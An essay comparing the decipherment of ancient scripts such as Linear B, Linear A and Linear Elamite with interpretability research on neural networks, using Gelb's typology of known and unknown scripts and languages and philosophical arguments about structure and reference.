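# Decipherment from Internal Evidence Alone, in Ancient Scripts and in Neural Networks

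## The four cases of decipherment and how a neural network compares

Decipherment means recovering a writing system or language that people once used but nobody can now read. Scholars have deciphered Egyptian hieroglyphs and Mesopotamian cuneiform, among others, but at least a dozen languages remain undeciphered. Some texts are hard to decipher because so little of them survives. Others pose a more basic problem, because the reader knows neither what the signs stand for nor what language they record. Specialists have long been pessimistic about deciphering texts of this second kind.

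Artificial neural networks, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem to pose a similar problem. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside the network, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out the meanings afterwards. Whether the decipherers' conclusion applies to neural networks depends on exactly what they concluded and on how closely a network resembles an unread text.

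### Gelb and Whiting's four cases

A script is distinct from the language it records. Ferrara and Tamburini (2022), in *Advanced Techniques for the Decipherment of Ancient Scripts*, give the example of Greek, which scribes wrote first in the Linear B syllabary, then in the Cypriot syllabary and finally in the Greek alphabet. So when a text is undeciphered, the script, the language or both may be unknown.

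The Assyriologist I. J. Gelb built a typology on this in *Records, Writing, and Decipherment*, published in the journal *Visible Language* in 1974. Gelb had reworked the paper's part on method with Robert M. Whiting, and the two published that part separately as *Methods of Decipherment* (1975).

In type 0, both the writing and the language are known, so there is little to decipher. Gelb's example is Punic, a form of Phoenician, written in Greek or Latin letters. These inscriptions help supply the vowels that the usual Phoenician script leaves out.

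In Type I, an unknown script records a known language. Ugaritic, from the Syrian site of Ras Shamra, is a clear example. Scholars correctly assumed that the texts were in a Semitic language close to Phoenician and Hebrew, and the script had only about thirty signs. Linear B also turned out to be Type I.

Type I problems can be solved because language is redundant. In any language, some sequences of sounds are common, others are rare and many never occur, and a phonetic script preserves these patterns. Replacing each letter with a new shape doesn't change where the repetitions occur. Gelb inferred that such a text needs no key other than its language, and that with enough text, a phonetic script in a known language "can and ultimately must be deciphered".

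He pushed this rule too far at least once. Maya had plenty of text and a known language, and even an early attempt by computer had failed to decipher it, so he concluded that the glyphs were not a phonetic writing system. Maya has since been deciphered, as Crystal Ponti notes in an article for History.com. The rule may still hold, but the failed attempts were poor evidence about what kind of script Maya was.

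Type II is known writing and unknown language. Etruscan is the standard example, and Linear A is often included too. Anyone who learns the alphabet can read an Etruscan inscription aloud, but most of the language remains obscure. Gelb compared this type to a code, which replaces whole words, whereas a cipher replaces letters or sounds. Learning a hundred entries in a code of ten thousand leaves nearly all of it unknown. That is why the short Etruscan–Punic text from Pyrgi in Italy helped so little, while the many Akkadian–Sumerian bilinguals helped scholars understand much of Sumerian.

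Type III, the double-unknown case, is unknown writing in an unknown language. Ferrara and Tamburini offer the Phaistos Disk, a single object from Crete with fewer than 250 signs, as a likely instance. Gelb had classed the disk as Type I because he thought that its language was probably known and that the difficulty was simply the shortage of text. Nobody can settle this by looking at the disk alone, because its type depends on what its language turns out to be. Gelb also warned that "known" and "unknown" are matters of degree. Latin is well known, Sumerian less so and Etruscan hardly at all, and an unknown language becomes better known once someone finds a related language.

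### The verdict and its condition

Gelb wrote that a Type III text "can be considered undecipherable" if it turns up "in cultural isolation where no outside information can be brought to bear". (The phrase "typically considered impossible" comes from later summaries.) His judgment doesn't apply when the text is not isolated, since outside sources can sometimes turn a Type III problem into Type I or Type II.

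The Cypriot syllabary, for example, looked like a double unknown until an inscription in both Cypriot and Phoenician helped scholars decipher it, and the language proved to be Greek. Nobody had recognised it because the syllabary's spelling conventions distorted the sound patterns so much. A move from Type III to Type II is much less useful. If the language really is unknown, a decipherer who learns to pronounce it ends up in about the same position as the Etruscologists.

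Current specialists hold a slightly milder version of this view. Ferrara and Tamburini call Type III "near-impossible". Marc Zender, a linguist at Tulane University whom Ponti interviewed, lists a known or reconstructible language among the conditions for decipherment and says the task is nearly impossible without one.

Gelb pointed out that an analyst of a double-unknown text can still collect the short elements that keep recurring and sort them into probable affixes and function words. This produces a preliminary grammar of the language, even though the analyst cannot understand a word of it. An analyst can therefore know quite a lot about the structure of a text that is "undecipherable" in Gelb's sense.

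### Outside facts, inside patterns and the test of success

Gelb borrowed from codebreaking the distinction between external information, which is what other sources reveal about the probable contents of a text, and internal information, which is what an analyst can learn from the text itself. The key to a decipherment has often been external, such as the names of Persian kings that Herodotus had recorded or the Greek version on the Rosetta Stone. Such a fact is called an anchor here because it ties a sign to something that people already understand.

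Even with a bilingual text, an analyst cannot match the two versions word for word, because a translation does not reliably reveal the exact wording of the original. Proper names are the exception. Scribes usually spell them by sound instead of translating them, so a name that the analyst can find in both versions gives the sound values of the signs that spell it.

Working from internal evidence, the analyst begins by counting distinct signs. About sixty suggests a syllabary, and several hundred suggests a script that mixes word-signs with syllable-signs. The analyst then lists how often each sign occurs, which signs it occurs next to, and whether it tends to appear at the beginning or end of a word. For some syllabaries, the analyst can use these lists to build a grid without knowing how to pronounce any of the signs. Signs in the same row seem to share a consonant, and signs in the same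 column seem to share a vowel. Once the sounds of a few signs are known, the rest follow almost automatically.

The two kinds of information overlap, because internal analysis also draws on background knowledge. Someone can infer a syllabary from a count of sixty signs only if they have seen other syllabaries. Gelb also recommended looking for what he called routines. If a tablet has numbers all the way down and a larger number in the last line, the word beside that number is almost certainly "total". Gelb counted this as internal analysis, but it depends on knowing how people keep accounts. Decipherers have therefore had more to work with than purely internal evidence.

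According to Gelb's abstract, the assumption of an underlying language also "provides the test of successful decipherment". In the paper he asked for a translation of a full text, since almost any scheme can make sense of a phrase or two. The translation should also fit what the text probably contains. For example, a list of measured goods should not be translated as magic spells. Ideally, the same method should also work on a text the decipherer has never seen.

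All of these tests need a language in which sense and nonsense look different. If someone assigns a syllable to every sign and good Greek comes out of one tablet after another, luck is a poor explanation. But when nobody knows the language, every assignment produces strings of unfamiliar syllables, and there is little reason to prefer one over another. Gelb did not spell out this last step, but Ferrara and Tamburini come close to it when they write that the two unknowns often make validation "altogether impossible". On this reading, the obstacle in Type III is mainly checking, since a decipherer might find the right answer and be unable to recognize it.

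### What is inside a network

A neural network does arithmetic in a series of layers. An input, such as a sentence, enters as lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds these numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes new lists to the next layer. The weights are the numbers the layers multiply by. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they differ from one sentence to the next. If a network were an ancient script, the activations would be something like the text, and the weights something like the scribe's habits.

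A single neuron, meaning one entry in one of those lists, is often a poor unit to study, though it seems the natural one to start with. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that individual neurons often respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores many more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features have to share neurons.

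A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for one thing. On the simplest account, the list of activations for an input *x* is roughly a weighted sum:

*h*(*x*) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a fixed direction that belongs to one concept, and each α measures how strongly that concept is present in this input. Barez and colleagues treat the formula as a useful approximation that fails in some settings. The days of the week, for example, can lie around a circle, which a single direction does not capture. They also define "feature" more strictly than we did above, since they require it to correspond to a human-interpretable concept.

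Researchers' tools for finding features include probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property, such as part of speech, from the activations. Researchers must choose the property and supply labelled examples to train the probe. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of features and how to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. Different training runs can produce different dictionaries.

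A method that uses no labels still relies on assumptions. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already accepted the theory that only a few features are active at a time and that they add up linearly. An epigrapher who counts signs similarly relies on what other scripts have been like.

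In an intervention, a researcher changes an internal value and observes the effect on the output. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example from work by Templeton and colleagues, who found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased its value, the network's output kept returning to the bridge.

### Carrying the four cases across

Gelb and Whiting were writing about inscriptions, so their typology applies to networks only by analogy. In this analogy, "writing" corresponds to which patterns of activation carry which concepts, and "language" corresponds to the concepts themselves. The writing is known if researchers can say where and how the network encodes a concept, and the language is known if people already have the concepts.

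A concept bottleneck model belongs under Type 0. Its designers force the computation through a layer whose units stand for concepts they chose in advance, so a bird classifier might have one unit for wing colour and another for beak shape. Reading such a model should be as trivial as reading plain text. In practice, a fixed list of concepts tends to make the model less accurate. Barez and colleagues describe newer designs that recover the accuracy by letting extra information through the bottleneck, but some of that information has no interpretation.

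Probing an ordinary language model for part of speech resembles Type I, because linguists know what a noun is but not how the network encodes it. The researcher has an advantage over Gelb's decipherer, because the probe is trained on labelled examples, which serve as a bilingual text of whatever length the researcher wants to make. Gelb's decipherer could in principle succeed without a bilingual, using only the statistics of the language. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it.

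The neural-network counterpart of Type II would be a feature that researchers can find but cannot translate. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes what one would look like. Researchers could find it reliably, measure when it is active and alter it to shift the network's behaviour in a repeatable way, but no human concept would fit it. No such feature has yet been confirmed, and how many trained networks contain, if any, is an open empirical question. The match with Etruscan is also imperfect, because the Etruscan alphabet gives a reader sounds, which occasionally spell a recognisable name, while a feature's location gives only coordinates.

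An example of Type III has to be somewhat contrived. Engineers have trained networks on the readings of electronic noses, which are arrays of gas sensors whose signals do not correspond to any human sense. If someone found the weights of such a network on an old disk, with no documentation and no sign that the inputs had anything to do with gas, the encoding, the concepts and the task would all be unknown. An ordinary language model does not obviously qualify, since its inputs and outputs are in languages that people can read.

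| Case | Script | Network | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0: both known | Punic in Greek or Latin letters | Concept bottleneck model | Unnamed information can leak past the named concepts |
| Type I: unknown writing, known language | Ugaritic | Probe for part of speech in a language model | Labels act as a bilingual of any length; the network may not use what the probe finds |
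| Type II: known writing, unknown language | Etruscan | Feature that researchers can locate and manipulate but not translate | Coordinates offer nothing like the sounds of a readable alphabet; no confirmed specimen |
| Type III: both unknown | Phaistos Disk, on Ferrara and Tamburini's reading | Undocumented electronic-nose network | The finder can run the network as often as needed |

The last entry in the table marks the biggest difference between the two fields. No one can get more text from the maker of the Phaistos Disk, but a network will process any input its finder constructs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers know the weights exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can intervene at any point with arbitrarily high precision. Shortage of text, which Gelb thought was the whole problem with the disk, is not a problem for networks. However, the finder of an unlabelled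 network does not know which inputs resemble the ones it was trained on.

Two other differences make a network harder to decipher than a script. First, a script records a language that people also spoke, and related languages may survive. A network's concepts exist nowhere else unless they coincide with human concepts or with those of another network. Second, scribes kept their signs apart because they wrote to be understood, whereas a network, if the superposition hypothesis is right, does something closer to printing several signs on top of one another.

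### Inventory, relations and reference

People who say they want to "read" a script or a network may be trying to answer any of three questions, and evidence that settles one may not help answer the others.

One is the inventory, the list of distinct elements. This list can be hard to compile. Rongorongo, the undeciphered script of Easter Island, has many signs that look nearly alike, and Ferrara and Tamburini report that scholars cannot tell whether these are variants of one sign or different signs. The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder is an attempt at an inventory for a neural network.

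Relations are the connections among the elements. In a script, these are which signs occur together, which endings alternate on the same stem, and which signs share a row in the grid. In a network, they are which features tend to be active together and which ones drive others. A circuit is the set of components and connections that jointly produce some behaviour.

Reference is what the elements stand for. In a script, signs stand for sounds, and the sounds make up words that stand for things. Scholars of Etruscan mostly know the sounds but not what the words mean. In a neural network, a feature might stand for bridges, plural nouns or something nobody has a word for. Pierucci and colleagues make a related distinction between designation, which is specifying which internal representation a researcher is studying, and interpretation, which is explaining what it encodes in human terms.

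In Ferrara and Tamburini's account, an internal decipherment should move roughly from the sign list to positions and grammatical patterns. It should assign sound values only in the sixth and last step, since the early steps can be done without them.

Standards for claims about networks tend to bring in reference sooner. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who adapt criteria from Jacqueline Harding, hold that activations *h*(*x*) represent a property *Z* only if they meet three conditions. The activations must carry enough information about *Z* for a probe to succeed. The network must use that information, so that removing it damages performance. And a researcher must be able to insert the information and make the network treat an input without *Z* as having it. All three conditions mention *Z*, so someone has to specify *Z* before testing can start.

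Interventions alone do not get around this. A researcher can suppress a feature without knowing what it stands for, but the experiment shows only how one internal value affects the output. That result is evidence about reference only if someone can read the output. The bridge experiment was informative because the network's answers were in English and concerned a bridge the researchers had heard of. The same experiment on the undocumented electronic-nose network would show only that one column of numbers changes when another does.

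## What internal evidence has achieved with real scripts

Arthur Evans began digging at Knossos in Crete in 1900 and found clay tablets in a script that he named Linear B. Nobody could read the signs or say what language they recorded until 1952, when Michael Ventris, a British architect who worked on the tablets in his spare time, did both. Ventris had been sending other scholars long working notes with his mistakes left in, and his collaborator John Chadwick used them to reconstruct the order of events in *The Decipherment of Linear B* (1958). The notes make it fairly clear which steps needed only the tablets and which needed outside information.

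### Patterns without sounds

Linear B has a little under ninety signs that occur in groups. That is too few for a script with one sign per word and too many for an alphabet, so the groups had to spell words syllable by syllable. The count also suggested that the syllables were simple ones such as *pa* or *ti*, as in Japanese kana. Chadwick remarks that many would-be decipherers skipped even this deduction.

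Other signs stood alone in front of numbers, and many were obvious pictures of horses, wheels, swords or women, so the tablets were mostly lists. As in Gelb's example, the word before the sum at the bottom of a list meant "total". In 1927 A. E. Cowley worked out that two words in the lists of women meant "boys" and "girls", though he guessed wrong about which was which. Scholars could reach these meanings without knowing the sounds of the signs, and Chadwick thought that someone might even understand an unknown language without learning to pronounce a single sign. But the method depended on recognisable pictures and sums that could be checked, which were anchors that happened to be on the tablets themselves.

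In the 1940s, Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, investigated whether the language written in Linear B changed the endings of its words, as Latin does, and whether it had genders. She showed that the word for "total" had one form in lists of men and another in lists of women. She also found words with three forms, one short and two longer. One example, in the sign numbers scholars now use, is 08-73-30-12, 08-73-30-41-36 and 08-73-30-41-57.

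The short form has sign 12 where the longer ones have sign 41. Kober realised that in a syllabary, this probably means the two signs share a consonant, even if the reader doesn't know which one. The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* illustrates this with the Italian word for "good", which is *buono* in the masculine and *buona* in the feminine. In syllables, these become *bu-o-no* and *bu-o-na*. The signs for *no* and *na* would look unrelated, but they share the consonant *n*.

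Kober deliberately stopped before assigning sounds to the signs. Palaima (2017) quotes Ventris acknowledging this, and adds that Ventris implicitly credited her with the first use of the grid that made him famous. Nobody knew exactly how she had spotted the patterns until Davis and Bronzo worked it out from her archive in *Deciphering Kober’s Contribution to the Decipherment of Linear B*, more than seventy years after her death.

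Ventris collected many more of these links. In 1951 Emmett Bennett published the tablets from Pylos, on the Greek mainland, with a reliable list of signs that separated real differences from variations in handwriting. Changes of case showed Ventris which signs probably shared a consonant. Pairs of masculine and feminine words showed which signs probably shared a vowel, since masculine words such as *dominus* and *servus* tend to end alike. Scribes' corrections also helped, since a sign that was rubbed out probably sounded similar to the one that replaced it. Chadwick compares this to his own typing, in which he hit *w* or *r* instead of *e* so often that anyone who studied enough of his errors could work out that the three keys were neighbours.

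The plain vowels were easier to find. In a script of this kind, a vowel in the middle of a word is usually part of a consonant-plus-vowel sign, but a word that starts with a vowel has to start with a vowel sign. Counts showed that signs 08, 38 and 61 were very common at the beginnings of words and much rarer in the middle, so they were probably vowels. Evans had thought that 08 and 61 looked like a double axe and a throne, and wrongly guessed that scribes used them to mark religious and royal words.

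### A small grid

Ventris arranged the links in a grid of the kind Gelb described, with a row for each consonant and a column for each vowel. Nine of the signs are enough to show how it worked:

| | Vowel 1 | Vowel 2 | Vowel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consonant A | 41 | 12 | 31 |
| Consonant B | 30 | 52 | 06 |
| Consonant C | 73 | 15 | |
| Consonant D | | 70 | |

This grid determines the signs' values only up to relabelling. It shows which signs share a consonant or a vowel, but not which consonant or vowel they share. Consonant A might be *s* or *t*, and vowel 1 might be *e* or *i*.

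The grid still greatly narrows the possible sound values. Suppose a complete grid had the five vowels and twelve consonants that Ventris eventually found, making sixty signs. It would reduce the number of ways to match signs to syllables from 60!, or about 8 × 10⁸¹, to 5! × 12!, or about 57 billion. A decipherer who learns the value of one sign also learns the consonant of its whole row and the vowel of its whole column, so eleven well-chosen signs would fix the values of all sixty. Ventris's real grid had gaps and several mistakes, but a few correct sound values could still reveal many others.

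### Where the outside facts came in

In a note sent out on 1 June 1952, Ventris asked whether the tablets might be in Greek. He called the note "a frivolous digression". Since 1940 he had favoured a language related to Etruscan as the language of the tablets, and he expected to disprove the Greek idea soon.

Ventris started with three sound values. Sign 08 was probably *a*, because so many words began with it. The other two values came from the Cypriot syllabary, which scholars had deciphered in the 1870s. Sign 06 looked like Cypriot *na*, so consonant B was *n* and vowel 3 was *a*. Sign 37, which he had put in the same column as sign 30, looked like Cypriot *ti*, so vowel 1 was *i*. Sign 30 combined consonant B with vowel 1, so it was *ni*.

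Next he guessed that Kober's sets of three were place names with their adjectives, like "Athens" and "Athenian". Homer mentions Amnisos, a harbour near Knossos, which a syllabary would have to spell something like *a-mi-ni-so*. Ventris looked for a word with 08 and 30 in the right places and found only one, 08-73-30-12. If that was Amnisos, then 73 was *mi* and 12 was *so*. The guess had a little support, because *mi* and *ni* share a vowel and he had already put 73 and 30 in the same column.

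Sign 12 made consonant A an *s* and vowel 2 an *o*, so 52 was *no*. Another common word, 70-52-12, now read *?o-no-so*, which was surely Knossos. The nine signs came out like this:

| | i | o | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 41 *si* | 12 *so* | 31 *sa* |
| n | 30 *ni* | 52 *no* | 06 *na* |
| m | 73 *mi* | 15 *mo* | |
| k | | 70 *ko* | |

Signs 15 and 31 appear in neither name, and Ventris got their values for free.

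Ventris turned to Greek only after this. The words for "boy" and "girl", 70-42 and 70-54, now began with *ko*, like early Greek *korwos* and *korwa*. The word for "total" became *to-so*, close to the Greek for "so much". Scholars had worked out these meanings from pictures and sums years before anyone knew how the words sounded, so Ventris could not have adjusted the meanings to suit Greek. He still warned his readers that his whole line of reasoning might fail.

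Outside information had also misled people. In the Cypriot syllabary, most words ending in *s* are written with a final *se*, because the script could not write a final consonant by itself. Linear B has a sign that looks like *se*, but it rarely ends a word, which scholars took as evidence that the language was not Greek. The Linear B scribes had left the final *s* out. Guesses based on the shapes of signs also did badly. John Myres, who edited the Knossos tablets, matched 32 Linear B signs to Cypriot ones and got about 11 right. Ernst Sittig added frequency counts and considered 14 of his identifications certain, but only three were correct. The grid gave Ventris a way to test such guesses, since a wrong value for one sign would carry over to its neighbours in the grid and produce nonsense in other words.

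### The tripod tablet

Carl Blegen, the excavator of Pylos, found more tablets in 1952 that Ventris had not used. The next spring he tried Ventris's sound values on one of them. He read *ti-ri-po-de* beside a picture of a three-legged cauldron and the number 2, and *tripode* is the Greek form for exactly two tripods. The tablet also had pictures of pots with different numbers of handles. The word beside the four-handled pot began with *qe-to-ro*, an early form of "four", and the words beside the three-handled pots began with *ti-ri*, "three". The word beside the pot with no handles was *a-no-we*, "without ears", since "ear" was the usual Greek word for a handle.

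This answered an objection that A. J. Beattie, professor of Greek at Edinburgh, later pressed. He suspected that Ventris had assumed certain Greek words to get the sound values and then cited the same words as proof. Chadwick replied that the words share too many signs for that to work. If someone decodes six English words as GOD, DOG, GO, DO, GOOD and ODD, they use only three letters, and a wrong guess about any letter would spoil the other words that contain it.

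The French linguist Pierre Chantraine, who accepted the decipherment, raised a more awkward point about its loose spelling rules. One series of signs covered both *l* and *r*, another covered *k*, *kh* and *g*, and scribes dropped many consonants, so it could be too easy to find some Greek word to fit. The overlap between words doesn't completely remove this worry. The pictures on the tripod tablet do much more to remove it, because they show how many handles each pot has independently of the spelling rules. The tablet finally convinced Bennett, who had been wavering for months.

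One word on the tablet is in the form for two objects although the number beside it is 1, which Chadwick attributes to a scribe's mistake. The decipherment is incomplete. Judson, in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, notes that Ventris had values for only about two-thirds of the signs when he announced his result, and that nearly one-sixth still have no secure value.

### A known language, in hindsight

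Gelb listed Linear B under Type I, where the language is known. Chadwick put it with the scripts in which both script and language are unknown, and called the later discovery that the language was Greek "irrelevant", since nobody could have used it at the start. Gelb was classifying the problem as it stood after the decipherment, and Chadwick as it stood before. In 1950 Ventris asked a dozen leading scholars what the language might be, and most of the ten who answered expected something closer to Hittite.

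This makes the record of past successes misleading. If a decipherer solves a script that looked like Type III by finding that its language is a familiar one, scholars later classify it as Type I. The list of solved Type III scripts will therefore be short or empty, however often this happens. A researcher facing a new script can't conclude much from that list, because the new script's type may not be known until someone has solved it.

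Linear B is consistent with Gelb's verdict, which covers only isolated texts. Ventris had Homer's place names, a related syllabary and eventually Greek. Stuff South Africa's *Cracking the code* (2026) states that every ancient language deciphered so far needed an anchor. Linear B fits this rule, even though it had no bilingual text.

If the language had not been Greek or any other known language, Ventris could still have built the grid. He might still have recognised Amnisos and Knossos, since place names often outlast the language that produced them, and from those he could have recovered many of the sounds. He would also have known the words for "total", "boy" and "girl". After that he would probably have got stuck, able to read the tablets aloud but understand little of them.

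### Linear A and the 2026 claim

Linear A is close to that position. The Minoans of Crete used it from about 1800 to 1450 BC, and Linear B developed from it. The two scripts share about sixty signs, so scholars can use the Linear B values to pronounce much of a Linear A text. This carries some risk, because related scripts sometimes use the same sign for different sounds. But the values do produce *pa-i-to*, which matches the Linear B spelling of the Cretan town of Phaistos. Scholars have also identified a word for "total", *ku-ro*, from its place beside sums. However, the language has no known relative, and the texts are fewer than for Linear B and are often bare inventories.

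In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist, announced that he had deciphered Linear A. He believes it records an extinct Semitic language, a forerunner of biblical Hebrew. The fullest account, AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), is a blog post by a writer who knows him socially. Di Mino started from a prayer formula that recurs at five sanctuaries. Its first word contains a sign, number 301, that does not occur in Linear B. He read the sign as *na*, which gave him *nawaya*, and connected this to the Semitic root N-W-Y, "to dwell". He then used Claude Code to write programs that searched the whole corpus, and proposed values for 40 signs and translations of 408 words.

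Cyrus Gordon had already argued in 1957 that Linear A was Semitic, but he won few people over. In the Biblical Archaeology Society's *Is Linear A Semitic?*, a former student of Gordon's complains that scholars rejected the theory mainly because they thought of Semites as desert people who did not go to sea. If so, that was a poor reason, since Ventris once wrongly dismissed Greek as the language of Linear B because it seemed historically implausible.

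There are better reasons to be cautious about the new claim. Semitic roots usually have three consonants, with vowels that change from form to form, and a decipherer can look for a match in Hebrew, Akkadian and several other languages. If the language is also extinct and otherwise unrecorded, the decipherer can explain any mismatch as a peculiarity of that language. It may then be easy to find a root that makes sense in a prayer. Running the same procedure with an unrelated language would help show how many plausible roots turn up by chance.

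Specialists can also check Di Mino's work against Linear B, which is in Greek. He says that his work supplies values for five Linear B signs that nobody could read before, so they can put those values into the words where the signs occur and see whether the results are Greek words. That test would be much harder to pass than producing a translation of a Minoan prayer.

The Semitic reading is still an unconfirmed proposal. Experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing it in June, and neither group appears to have published a verdict since. Stuff South Africa wrote in September that the case showed "both the appeal and the catch" of using AI in decipherment. In a December article for Arkeonews, Leman Altuntaş (2026) still described Minoan as a lost language.

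Altuntaş was reporting on a study by Brent Davis, one of the two scholars who worked in Kober's archive. Davis assigned experimental sound values to all 45 signs on the Phaistos Disk and found that the result could closely resemble the structure of Linear A. If he is right, the disk may also record Minoan. That would be progress on how the two scripts are related, but nobody would yet understand the disk or the Linear A texts.

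### Linear Elamite and the names of kings

Linear Elamite was used in what is now Iran around 2000 BC, and only a few dozen inscriptions survive. Scholars had much better anchors for this script. A stone monument from the city of Susa has inscriptions in both Akkadian and Linear Elamite, and early in the twentieth century scholars used it to identify the names of the king Puzur-Inshushinak and the god Inshushinak. The names let them read a handful of signs, but progress then nearly stopped for decades.

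The French archaeologist François Desset restarted the decipherment of Linear Elamite with a group of inscribed silver vessels. Cuneiform texts supplied the names of kings who might appear on them. One word on the vessels had four signs, the last two identical, which fits the royal name Shilhaha. The repeated sign was internal evidence that picked out the word, but Desset needed the outside list of kings to work out how it sounded. In 2022 he and four colleagues published what they called the decipherment of the script, with values for nearly all of its common signs.

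Accounts differ on how widely other specialists accept the proposed decipherment of Linear Elamite. Smithsonian magazine's *Have Scholars Finally Deciphered a Mysterious Ancient Script?* reported that the researchers' peers were hotly debating the claim. A rejoinder, *Correcting misconceptions from a Smithsonian magazine article on Linear Elamite research*, asked which peers the magazine meant. Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear Elamite, part 2* (2026) noted that by April 2026 France 24 was reporting comparisons between Desset and Champollion, who deciphered Egyptian hieroglyphs. Press coverage doesn't settle the question. Many of the vessels came from a private collection with little record of where they were found, and there are so few inscriptions that little new text is available for repeating Blegen's test.

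Even if every value is right, Gelb's limit still holds, because scholars already knew a good deal of the Elamite language from later cuneiform texts, some of which have parallel versions in other languages. Elamite has no accepted relatives, but a language is "known" in Gelb's sense if there is an independent record of it.

### Rongorongo and Proto-Elamite

Rongorongo, the script of Easter Island, is hard to decipher because only about two dozen inscribed objects survive and scholars have not settled the sign list. Its language is probably an older form of Rapanui, which people on the island still speak, so it looks like a Type I case and should otherwise be solvable.

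In 1958 the German ethnologist Thomas Barthel identified part of a tablet known as Mamari as a lunar calendar. The passage has a long run of crescent signs, divided into groups by a repeated sequence, and there are about as many crescents as nights in a month. Visitors to the island had written down the traditional names of those nights, which supported the identification. It also helped that a crescent moon looks much the same from anywhere. Scholars know roughly what the passage is about, but nobody can read it or say which signs, if any, spell the name of a particular night.

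Scholars used arithmetic to work out the number signs of Proto-Elamite, a script used in Iran around 3000 BC. More than 1,600 tablets survive, most of them accounts, and many have entries on one side and their total on the other. Suppose three entries have four, five and three small strokes, and the total has one circle and two strokes. Then a circle is worth ten strokes. From many such sums, scholars established that the scribes used different number systems for different kinds of goods. Similar number signs on early tablets from Mesopotamia helped confirm the results.

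Number signs are unusual because someone who knows how they add up and carry over knows nearly everything about what they mean. This isn't true of the rest of the tablet. The sums are the same whether the scribe was counting sheep or workers, and only pictures or comparisons with Mesopotamian accounts can help to decide which. Scholars can often recognise the heading, entries and total of a Proto-Elamite tablet, but they cannot read the words. They have no bilingual text or confirmed names, and although the script is called Proto-Elamite, they don't know whether its language was an early form of Elamite.

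### Gelb on Maya

Gelb's mistake about Maya is a reason to be careful with claims that a decipherment is impossible, including his own. He made it in 1974, but the Soviet scholar Yuri Knorozov had published phonetic readings of the glyphs in 1952, the same year as Ventris's announcement. Knorozov relied on outside information, a sixteenth-century list by Diego de Landa, a Spanish bishop in Yucatán who had asked a Maya informant to write the letters of the alphabet. The informant seems to have written signs for syllables that sounded like the Spanish names of the letters. Most scholars had read the list as an alphabet and dismissed it because it made no sense as one.

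Scholars had also learned more from internal evidence than Gelb allowed. They could already read Maya dates, and in 1960 Tatiana Proskouriakoff noticed that the dates on monuments at Piedras Negras fell into sets, each spanning no more than a human lifetime. She inferred that the monuments recorded the births and reigns of rulers. Without knowing how to pronounce the glyphs for those events, she identified them from their positions beside the dates.

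Gelb based his verdict on Maya on other people's failures, which can come from a bad assumption about the script. His verdict on isolated Type III texts is better supported, because readings of such texts are hard to check. In every success described here, decipherers had something to check their readings against, even if it was only a drawing of a pot.

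## The view that structure alone cannot fix meaning

Ventris could check his readings against Homer's place names and drawings of pots. On the most pessimistic view of decipherment, he needed external evidence of this kind, because internal evidence can show how the elements of a system relate to one another, but no amount of it can show what any of them stands for. Philosophers, codebreakers and statisticians have each made arguments of this sort, which differ in how much they prove.

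### Newman on structure

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that, beyond what people perceive directly, they can know only the structure of the world. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman replied a year later that this would amount to knowing almost nothing.

Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that the relations match. Three brothers ranked by age have the same structure as three mountains ranked by height. Now suppose we know only that some relation ranks three hidden objects. In logic, a relation can be any set of ordered pairs, so we can call the objects *a*, *b* and *c* and rank them by writing down the pairs (*a*, *b*), (*b*, *c*) and (*a*, *c*). We can rank any three objects this way, so all we really know is that there are three of them. Newman's general claim is that any collection can have any structure "provided there are the right number of them",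 which *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* (Bueno and Meier, 2019) restates in set theory.

Newman's objection is too strong to apply directly to a script. A decipherer of Linear B can see particular relations among the signs on the clay, such as sign 30 coming before sign 12, and so knows more than that some relation exists. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, separates two readings of the objection. On the first, people know only that suitable relations exist, which tells them only how many objects there are. On the second, they know one particular structure, which tells them a great deal about how the objects are related but not which objects they are. The second reading is much less pessimistic, and it fits the decipherer's situation.

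### A permutation worked through

The philosopher Hilary Putnam developed a related argument in the 1970s and 1980s that knowing which sentences of a language are true and which are false does not settle what its words refer to. A language with three names and two other expressions is enough to show this.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "London" | London | Cairo |
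| "Cairo" | Cairo | Sydney |
| "Sydney" | Sydney | London |
| "is in England" | is in England | is in Egypt |
| "is north of" | is north of | is warmer than (on yearly average) |

"London is north of Cairo" is true on the ordinary interpretation. On the permuted one it means that Cairo is warmer than Sydney, which is also true. "Sydney is in England" is false on both interpretations, since on the permuted one it means that London is in Egypt. Every sentence built from these five expressions has the same truth value on both interpretations, including sentences with "not", "and" or "every city". A person who knew only which sentences were true could not tell the two interpretations apart.

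The recipe works for any language of this kind. For any shuffle of the objects, each name now refers to the object that replaces its old one, and each predicate applies to the objects that replace those it applied to before. There are *n*! ways to shuffle *n* objects, so ten objects give 3,628,800. More sentences don't rule out any of these shuffles, because each shuffle preserves the truth value of every sentence.

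Putnam was arguing against the view that the world is the way it is regardless of how anyone thinks of it, and was not writing about decipherment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, a realist must either say that a theory could pass every conceivable test and still be false, or accept that words such as "cat" are massively indeterminate. Few philosophers accept the second option. *The Price of Inscrutability* discusses arguments that nothing settles whether "London" refers to London or Sydney, and tries to show that the consequences of accepting their conclusion are unacceptable.

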